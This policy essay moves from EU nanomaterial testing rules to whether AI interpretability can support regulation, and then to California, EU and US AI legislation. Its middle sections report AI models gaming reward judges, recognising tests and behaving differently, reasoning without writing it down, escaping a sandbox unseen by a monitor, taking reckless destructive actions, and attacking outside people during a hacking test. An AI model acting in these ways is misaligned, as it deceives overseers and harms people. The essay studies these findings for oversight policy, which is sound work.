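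The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) requires a company to describe the size, shape and surface of each nanoscale form, or of a group of similar forms, and to show that it has controlled the risks. If the information does not exist, the company may have to produce it. For example, the basic test for short-term poisoning now normally uses inhalation instead of swallowing, since people are more likely to breathe in a nanomaterial. The regulation sets no general limit on nanoscale particles, so it is closer to a process rule than a substantive one.

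Companies cannot comply with a testing requirement until somebody has worked out how to do the tests. Much of the shared work on methods took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006. Its members divided up the testing of 14 representative materials. EPA chaired the working party and sponsored environmental tests of five of the materials, including silver nanoparticles and two kinds of carbon nanotube. American public money therefore helped produce the kind of knowledge that a testing rule needs, although the rule itself was introduced in Europe.

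The Commission relied on this shared work only in part. It followed OECD guidance on examining the lungs of animals that have repeatedly inhaled a nanomaterial. It also recognised that a standard OECD test for genetic damage, which uses bacteria, can be unsuitable. Some nanoscale particles cannot get through a bacterium's cell wall, so a harmful material might pass the test because it never reached the DNA. In such cases, the company must use mammalian cells or another internationally recognised method.

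The Commission made testing compulsory while some of the methods were unfinished, and left officials to improve them afterwards. It could not yet use computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure to decide which nanomaterials to test first, so it used poor solubility in water as a rough warning sign. It also asked the European Chemicals Agency to write further guidance on applying the tests.

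Europe went further than the United States, and the older chemicals laws explain this better than differences in research do. The Commission only had to spell out what an existing duty meant for very small particles, while EPA had to create a new duty for listed chemicals, and companies disputed its authority to ask about particle size at all. Research is a weaker explanation because both governments could use the OECD's work and most countries that fund science had a nanotechnology programme.

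### Did research replace rules?

There is some evidence that the United States used research and voluntary reporting in place of regulation. Campaigners petitioned EPA in 2008 to regulate nanomaterials more strictly, but the agency was waiting for data from its voluntary scheme to help it decide what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Engineered Nanoscale Materials and Derivative Products*, a briefing for legislators, lists more research funding among Congress's options and raises the possibility that the difficulties would resolve over time without significant legislation.

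The voluntary scheme can explain only part of the delay. Almost twelve years passed between EPA's first public meeting in June 2005 and the final rule in January 2017, and EPA knew less than a third of the way through that the scheme had left large gaps. The research budget is even harder to blame, because there is no obvious candidate for a rule that would have passed without the research. The nanotechnology bills that the House passed in 2008 and 2009 would have revised the research programme, and the Senate acted on neither.

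The other possibility is that nanomaterials proved less dangerous than feared, so that light regulation was enough. By January 2009 EPA had found nothing in the voluntary submissions that called for urgent action, but this was weak reassurance because few of them contained toxicity data. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* reported that some early studies had raised concerns about health and the environment. Limited harm might explain why EPA has required little more since 2017, but it cannot explain why EPA chose a voluntary scheme in 2008, because the agency said at the time that it did not know enough to assess the risks.

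The files that companies must submit in Europe could help settle this, because many of the same materials are probably sold in the United States without equivalent tests. If the files show that nanoscale forms are rarely more harmful than larger particles of the same chemical, American restraint will look sensible, though that may have been luck. If they show many unexpected hazards, the American reporting rule was too weak. But companies write the files and may group similar materials together, so an independent laboratory would need to check a sample.

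Those results would show whether stricter rules were justified, but not why the United States did without them. To explain that, a historian would need the records of the White House budget office's review and of EPA's decisions after the first compulsory reports arrived in 2018. Evidence that officials repeatedly put off a testing rule because research was under way would support the substitution claim, while evidence that they compared the reports with the research and found little to worry about would support the more innocent explanation.

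Long-term health records of people who work with nanomaterials would also help, since these workers are likely to inhale more of the material than anyone else. NIOSH is the obvious agency to collect the records. It spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology research in 2024, but the 2026 budget request includes no money for that research.

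## Whether interpretability can support a standard

In a 2023 letter to President Biden, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included the firm's founders, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The firm told the House of Lords the same thing, and its partner Martin Casado repeated it at a US Senate forum.

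The claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects responses to it. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known better. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody who made the claim has corrected it with either government.

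Most opponents of early AI rules argue that the science is too immature to support them. The letter to Biden relied on the opposite idea, that the scientific problem had been solved and the worry behind the guidelines was out of date. In his 2024 essay, Casado asked for knowledge of AI's risks, which is different from knowledge of its inner workings, so he could hold both positions. But a legislator who accepted either one would have had little reason to pass rules.

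Casper thought the researchers bore some of the blame. In May 2024, just after Anthropic published a large interpretability study, he suggested that "safety washing", or making a company look safer than it is, might explain Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. He had written ten predictions about what the study might achieve, and he judged that it had achieved three. Its researchers had found striking examples inside a model, but they had not picked a fault in advance and shown that their method could fix it better than simpler methods. He also thought Anthropic's publicity had encouraged claims like the one in the letter.

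Other researchers replied that Anthropic had never claimed success. Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, had just told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead". Casper called the reply basically fair, though he still wanted researchers to write so that their results were harder to misuse. The investors were responsible for their own false statement. Casper's complaint about simpler methods matters more here, because a regulator has no use for an interpretability test if a simpler test works better.

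### What a standard needs

A standard should let a company and an official who distrust each other test the same product and get the same answer. That takes at least five things:

- a repeatable measurement, so that two laboratories testing one model get nearly the same result;
- known error rates, meaning how often the test misses a real fault and how often it condemns a sound model;
- a pass mark, which somebody has to choose and defend;
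- resistance to gaming, so that a developer can't improve the score without improving the model;
- access for outside testers to whatever the test examines.

The exhaust limits of the 1970s met most of these conditions. Process rules need fewer of them, because an official can check that a company has filed a report without deciding which result would be bad enough to stop a sale.

### What the main methods measure

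Interpretability researchers work mostly with activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. These change with every word, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive answers, records the model's activations for each, and finds a set of weights that separates the two groups. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and a total above some threshold counts as deception. The researcher can then test the probe on new answers and count its mistakes.

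Probes therefore come closest to having known error rates, but those rates apply only to material like the examples used to measure them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically.

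A probe also requires the researcher to know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and approximates each set of activations *a* as a sum of a few of them. The sum is written *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a pattern and nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero. People or other AI models then name each feature from the texts in which it is strong.

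*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, reports that the company trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's activations as a sum of features, on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These labels are useful leads for an investigation but a poor measurement, because the sum never matches the activations exactly and two laboratories that train separate autoencoders on the same model can get different lists of features.

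Circuit tracing maps how a model's features influence one another on the way to an answer. In a 2025 example, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found a feature for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the equivalent pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas feature helped cause the original answer. But Anthropic said at the time that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and that a short prompt could take hours to analyse.

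A demonstration that Yudkowsky saw in 2024 shows how useful a partial explanation can be. Language models then often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that, in a small open model, the question strongly activated parts of the network associated with dates, the 11 September attacks and Bible verses. As a date or verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but remarked that a programmer could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program.

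### What happened when researchers tested the methods

The most relevant experiment for a regulator is an audit that Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed weaknesses in the automated judges that score answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the judges gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where none belonged. The researchers then gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about this objective and asked them to find what was wrong with it.

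Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed. The successful teams had access to both the training data and the model's internals, so the experiment is better evidence for giving testers that access than for any one method. One model and four teams are far too few to establish an error rate.

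DeepMind's results were less encouraging. Its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how closely the sums of features matched the original activations. In hindsight the team thought this was a mistake, because nobody knew how close a match had to be before it was useful. In practical tasks, the researchers expected detectors built from features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something. The Federation of American Scientists' memo had listed the removal of memorised secrets among the benefits of interpretability, so the poor unlearning results weakened one of the arguments for funding it.

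In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would choose specific safety problems, try the simplest method first and measure whether it worked. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the change as a way to tie the research to tasks with objective results. One obstacle to the older goal was self-repair. If a researcher switches off part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an important component can look unimportant.

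Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and it does not call the larger ambition useless. Some researchers still object to the new direction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work judged only by its scores will drive out work that aims at understanding. It also points out that tools which translate activations into plain English can hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to reveal, a danger DARPA also recognises in its AI Forge challenges. DeepMind's change is useful for setting a standard because it produces the comparisons Casper wanted, but it also makes a single test for a safe model less likely, since each method now comes with its own narrow task.

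#### Why a clean result is weak evidence

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to give robust guarantees. Wiblin summarised the more modest hope that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Such a method would still miss about 19 percent of what it was meant to detect.

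An interpretability test can provide stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of models have a dangerous hidden goal, and that a test detects half of those goals and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound models. A finding raises the chance that a model has such a goal from 5 percent to about 57 percent, while a blank result lowers it only to about 2.6 percent. Researchers can also follow up a finding by suppressing the suspicious feature and seeing what changes, but a blank result gives them nothing to investigate.

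The asymmetry depends on false alarms being rare. If the test wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound models, a positive result would raise the chance that a model has a hidden goal to only about 12 percent. Nobody can yet put real figures into this calculation, because nobody has a large collection of ordinary models known for certain to have or lack hidden goals.

### Models that recognise tests

The best new argument for funding interpretability is that behaviour has become a less reliable guide to safety. Testers usually put a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could cheat unnoticed, and watch what it does. If the model detects that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave for a customer.

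In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas AI models' ability to recognise a test and behave differently during it has grown along with their general capability. An inspector can't look for that ability by reading the code.

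According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran into the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not want, had unexpectedly dropped to zero in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction representing test recognition, and subtracted it while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time.

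The 8 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate. The subtraction only partly suppressed test recognition, so the real figure could be higher. It may also have disturbed something else in the model and caused bad behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. Even so, the researchers showed that the zero was misleading, which rerunning the original tests would not have done. Their method was also simple, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it despite years of work on them.

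Later models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers used internal readouts to examine transcripts of automated audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked test recognition to a particular choice the model made. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

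cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or might take a risk because it thinks no one will get hurt. The 43 percent figure cannot tell a reader which, and without the size of the effect nobody can correct the audit's results for it.

#### The British institute's warning

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own evidence on 2 December 2026. The problem also affects how companies monitor their models in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a company typically has one AI model check the actions of another and the reasoning that model writes down as it plans. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make these checks work are weakening, "some faster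 than we anticipated".

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. This is a different quantity from Anthropic's 43 percent, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. Since these were tests, the suspicion was correct. A researcher would also need the rate in real use to know how much it matters.

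Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any visible working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning cannot detect the reasoning it leaves out.

The institute's researchers also told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused the task in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16 percent of all runs. The researchers had also used the weakest sandbox and a version with its safeguards switched off, and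 the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. They concluded that monitoring is still useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

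Testers have been advised to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Behavioural tests therefore have the same asymmetry as interpretability. Misbehaviour in a test gives the developer useful evidence, but good behaviour may only mean that the model noticed the test.

This is a good reason to fund interpretability, but it does not make the methods ready for a standard. A developer could also make them unreliable. If it trained a model until a detector for test recognition stopped responding, the score would improve whether the model had stopped recognizing tests or still recognized them in a way the detector did not pick up. To guard against this, a tester would need methods that the developer had not used in training, and some knowledge of which ones it had used.

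### How developers use interpretability before a release

Interpretability played a supporting part in a leading developer's assessment of its own model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic drew on behavioural audits, trial use inside the company, checks on the training data, experience with previous models, and tests of whether the model could keep secrets or act covertly. It wrote that it was "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on recent models.

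Interpretability staff came closer to a decision at an earlier stage. For Mythos Preview, the company introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before employees could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on the model's system card (the developer's technical document about the model), describes a reviewing team that included interpretability researchers. The testing period was a real checkpoint, but the company designed and staffed it and could change it.

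By June interpretability had a larger role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as violations while carrying them out. Anthropic also found that the model thought about how graders would score it, sometimes without writing this down, and that it did so less in ordinary use than in training.

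Watching the model's actions could have revealed the recklessness, but not whether the model had detected that it was breaking a rule. Engineers need to know this because a model that hasn't learned the rule needs different training from one that has learned it but breaks it anyway. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be low and put Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards. That decision may have been right, but no outsider could say what results from the analysis would have changed it.

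Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges some of this uncertainty, listing among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), where he describes the company's risk judgements as "a function of vibes". He says it gathers a good deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wanted to know what score on the biological weapons tests would have led to a different one. The same question applies even more strongly to interpretability, where the measurements are newer.

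Outside testers mostly see less than the company does. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.2 on query access to the model, a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and some other information from Anthropic. Its access to the model was closer to that of the team that failed in the 2025 audit than to that of the three teams that succeeded. METR drafted the summary of the assessment, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR had much more internal information for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

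### What a law could require now

A legislature could already require developers to disclose how they use interpretability. A useful disclosure would state which version of the model the researchers examined, which methods they used, what they looked for and what they found. It should include searches that found nothing, because otherwise the easiest way for a company to comply would be to do no searches.

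A standard could also require developers that can suppress a model's recognition of tests to publish its safety results with and without the suppression. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures would have been zero without it and about 8 percent with it. An official who saw only the zero would have been badly misinformed. Neither figure is exactly right, but the gap between them is informative. The developer would have to explain how it ruled out side effects of the suppression, which DeepMind regards as a central difficulty of the method.

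A law could also feasibly require companies to admit outside testers. To use interpretability methods, testers need the model's activations and preferably some of its training data, which companies don't normally give customers. Developers reasonably fear that somebody could steal the model. The law could let testers work on the company's computers and take away only their results, as long as the company couldn't choose which results they published. Testers would also need enough time, since some methods are slow.

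Access would help researchers estimate the missing error rates. They could plant hidden goals in many copies of a model, mix these with untouched copies and ask auditors to tell them apart. This would take many trials. If auditors missed 2 of 20 planted goals, their apparent miss rate would be 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. Planted goals may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, but it reports that small changes to its normal training do not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, so researchers have few natural examples to compare with the planted ones.

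Interpretability can't yet support a pass mark. If a law barred any model for which more than 20 percent of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for test recognition, Mythos 5.2 would fail, and so would the three earlier models that cheema lists. But the score depends on the choice of transcripts, the tools for reading activations and the AI judge, all of which the developer controls. The developer could pass by choosing duller transcripts. No one knows whether 20 percent is safer than 40 either, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless would be harmless on this point. Unlike the engineers who limited the temperature of reactor cladding, interpretability researchers don't yet know which internal quantity to limit.

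Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has started work that might eventually lead to a standard. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, it offered to help companies develop practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute knows where practice is weakest because some of the same researchers had already drawn on 25 interviews with experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, published in May, of how auditing, monitoring and investigation might become harder. Disclosure and access would not have to wait for formal standards, and both would give the people writing them better evidence than developers now volunteer.

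## AI laws that did not wait for interpretability

California and the European Union had both enacted binding duties for frontier developers by the end of 2025, although interpretability researchers could not yet tell legislators what to measure inside a model. Both laws require companies to test their models, publish safety information and report serious incidents, but neither requires them to explain how their models work. Members of Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to copy California's rules, override them, or both.

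### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. In between, experts he had appointed wrote a report on frontier AI policy that influenced the new law. Fei-Fei Li co-led the group, and Rishi Bommasani was one of the main writers. Both had signed the 2024 statement asking for strong evidence before strict rules, and in this case a law followed the report within months. But the experts had studied policy questions, such as what companies should disclose, and did no new research on how models work internally.

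The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's emergency services office about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.

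Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

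Interpretability could help with one of these duties, reporting critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Researchers who study a model's internals might notice deception that others would miss, but SB 53 does not require companies to look for it that way.

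The enforcement record is short. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but OpenAI had also written the wording it called ambiguous.

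From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. This is a weak trigger because nobody has to act on the recommendation, and the department need not consider whether the safety duties are strong enough.

### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document each model, give necessary information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of California's threshold) poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

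Legislators wrote these duties in broad terms and left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners, and published it in July 2025, more than two months late. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

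Signatories to the code decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and usually have to bring in outside evaluators. The code also lists safeguards they might use. The one closest to interpretability is an "emerging" method, making a model's written reasoning transparent. This method is optional, so the experts could acknowledge a promising line of research without making the code depend on it.

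A developer that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power SB 53 does not give California. For a hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with a $1 million penalty in California.

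The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Four months is too short to judge a regulator that has to request documents, examine a model and hear the company's defence before fining anyone. Europe has shown that a legislature can write such duties before the science is mature, but not yet that the duties make models safer.

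### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy will last only if both parties write it.

The federal draft borrows heavily from California's law. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. It also defines catastrophic risk by the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The closest precursor of these federal duties was therefore a state process rule rather than a research programme. The draft's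 maximum fine, $1 million a day, is much higher than California's.

The draft's main addition is mandatory auditing. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and the power to license private auditors. A large developer would have to hire one to check whether it followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A company can comply with SB 53 by following a lax plan, but that plan could fail the draft's audit, which brings the draft close to a substantive rule.

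Auditors would need enough access to company materials to do their work and would report to CAISI, which could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or relied on obsolete methods. But each developer would choose its own auditor, and people harmed by an AI model could not sue the auditor that had approved it. CAISI would therefore have to be willing to revoke licences, even though the companies it would be checking are among the most powerful in the country.

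In exchange for these duties, the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office told reporters that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill made the federal standards a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum.

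Interpretability appears in two places in the official summary, and neither creates a duty for developers. It is one of the subjects on which CAISI would write voluntary security standards, with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It is also one of the topics for a federal prize competition, along with chip design, border security and the modernisation of old government software.

The summary contains no mechanism for turning the results into rules. Congress's auditors would have to report on federal laws that burden AI innovation and on whether model weights are sufficiently protected, but no agency would have to respond. The expiry of preemption comes closest, because states could legislate again after three years unless Congress acted, but that would happen regardless of what researchers had found.

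Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, but describes it as the best chance yet for significant federal action. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. House Democrats' AI commission thought the draft did too little, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

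### The research bills move first

Three weeks after the draft came out, the House science committee approved a separate bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill, also by Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year, up from the maximum of $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed.

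The committee also voted 29 to 0 for a national computing resource for AI researchers. Several of the other bills it approved that day proposed voluntary measures, including guidelines on opening federal data to AI training, a template for documenting models and a programme for tracking AI flaws. None would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

The June draft had combined money for research with duties on developers. On 23 July the duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Obernolte with Trahan and four other cosponsors. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the split, a legislator could vote for the research without voting for the duties.

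Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in Washington had largely stalled by the end of November. But Democrats had won control of both the House and the Senate starting in January, and their leaders had joined calls for a bill. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority there. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a binding law would need many Republican votes.

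### How Dario Amodei's position changed

Anthropic's chief executive, a leading advocate of interpretability research, warned in *The urgency of interpretability* in April 2025 that AI was advancing faster than this research (Amodei, 2025). He wanted companies and academics to speed it up, and governments to adopt light rules on disclosing safety practices and use export controls to buy time. He thought it was too early to make interpretability tests compulsory. Anthropic aimed for interpretability methods to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

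Amodei called for stronger rules in June 2026, rather than waiting until 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that disclosure had been the right place to start because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. A detailed law might have produced "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law later. He argued that the risks had now arrived, and his main example was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

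He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

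None of these tests has to wait for interpretability. Amodei changed his position because of what a model could do, which testers can observe from outside. His change could also be used to argue for waiting, since a law written in 2024 might have tested for the wrong things. That is a fair reason to learn about the harm before writing detailed tests, but not to wait until researchers can explain the model's internal workings.

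In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally;
- compulsory testing and auditing;
- evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors;
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

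Interpretability is not among the five, though Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

Anthropic has adopted some of the principles voluntarily, but its speed limit shows how far voluntary action can fall short. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company now waits 14 days before a new model may help improve future ones, while Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. An executive who worries about competitors can reasonably accept a long wait only if those competitors must wait too. Amodei makes the same argument when he says that one company's defection could put the public at risk.

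### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker than Amodei's essays suggested. It would require evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes him and several other critics.

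To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. He also thought the bill would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

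Hashim considers the provisions in Anthropic's draft bill on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

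Six weeks later, Amodei's outline took a different position on each of the disputed points.

| Proposal | Who checks developers | How officials could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Attorneys general seek an injunction for violations | Preempted on model development for three years |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court | Preempted on frontier AI |
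| Amodei's outline, November | Government agencies or testers they license | The government blocks a release or training run through an administrative process | Free to go further in most areas |

The outline also keeps companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new law, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Public criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may always have wanted more than his lobbyists thought Congress would accept. Either way, the text that Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of what it wants, because Amodei's essay does not bind the company's lobbyists.

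### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. He had made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Some people who do not oppose regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no rules are needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public.

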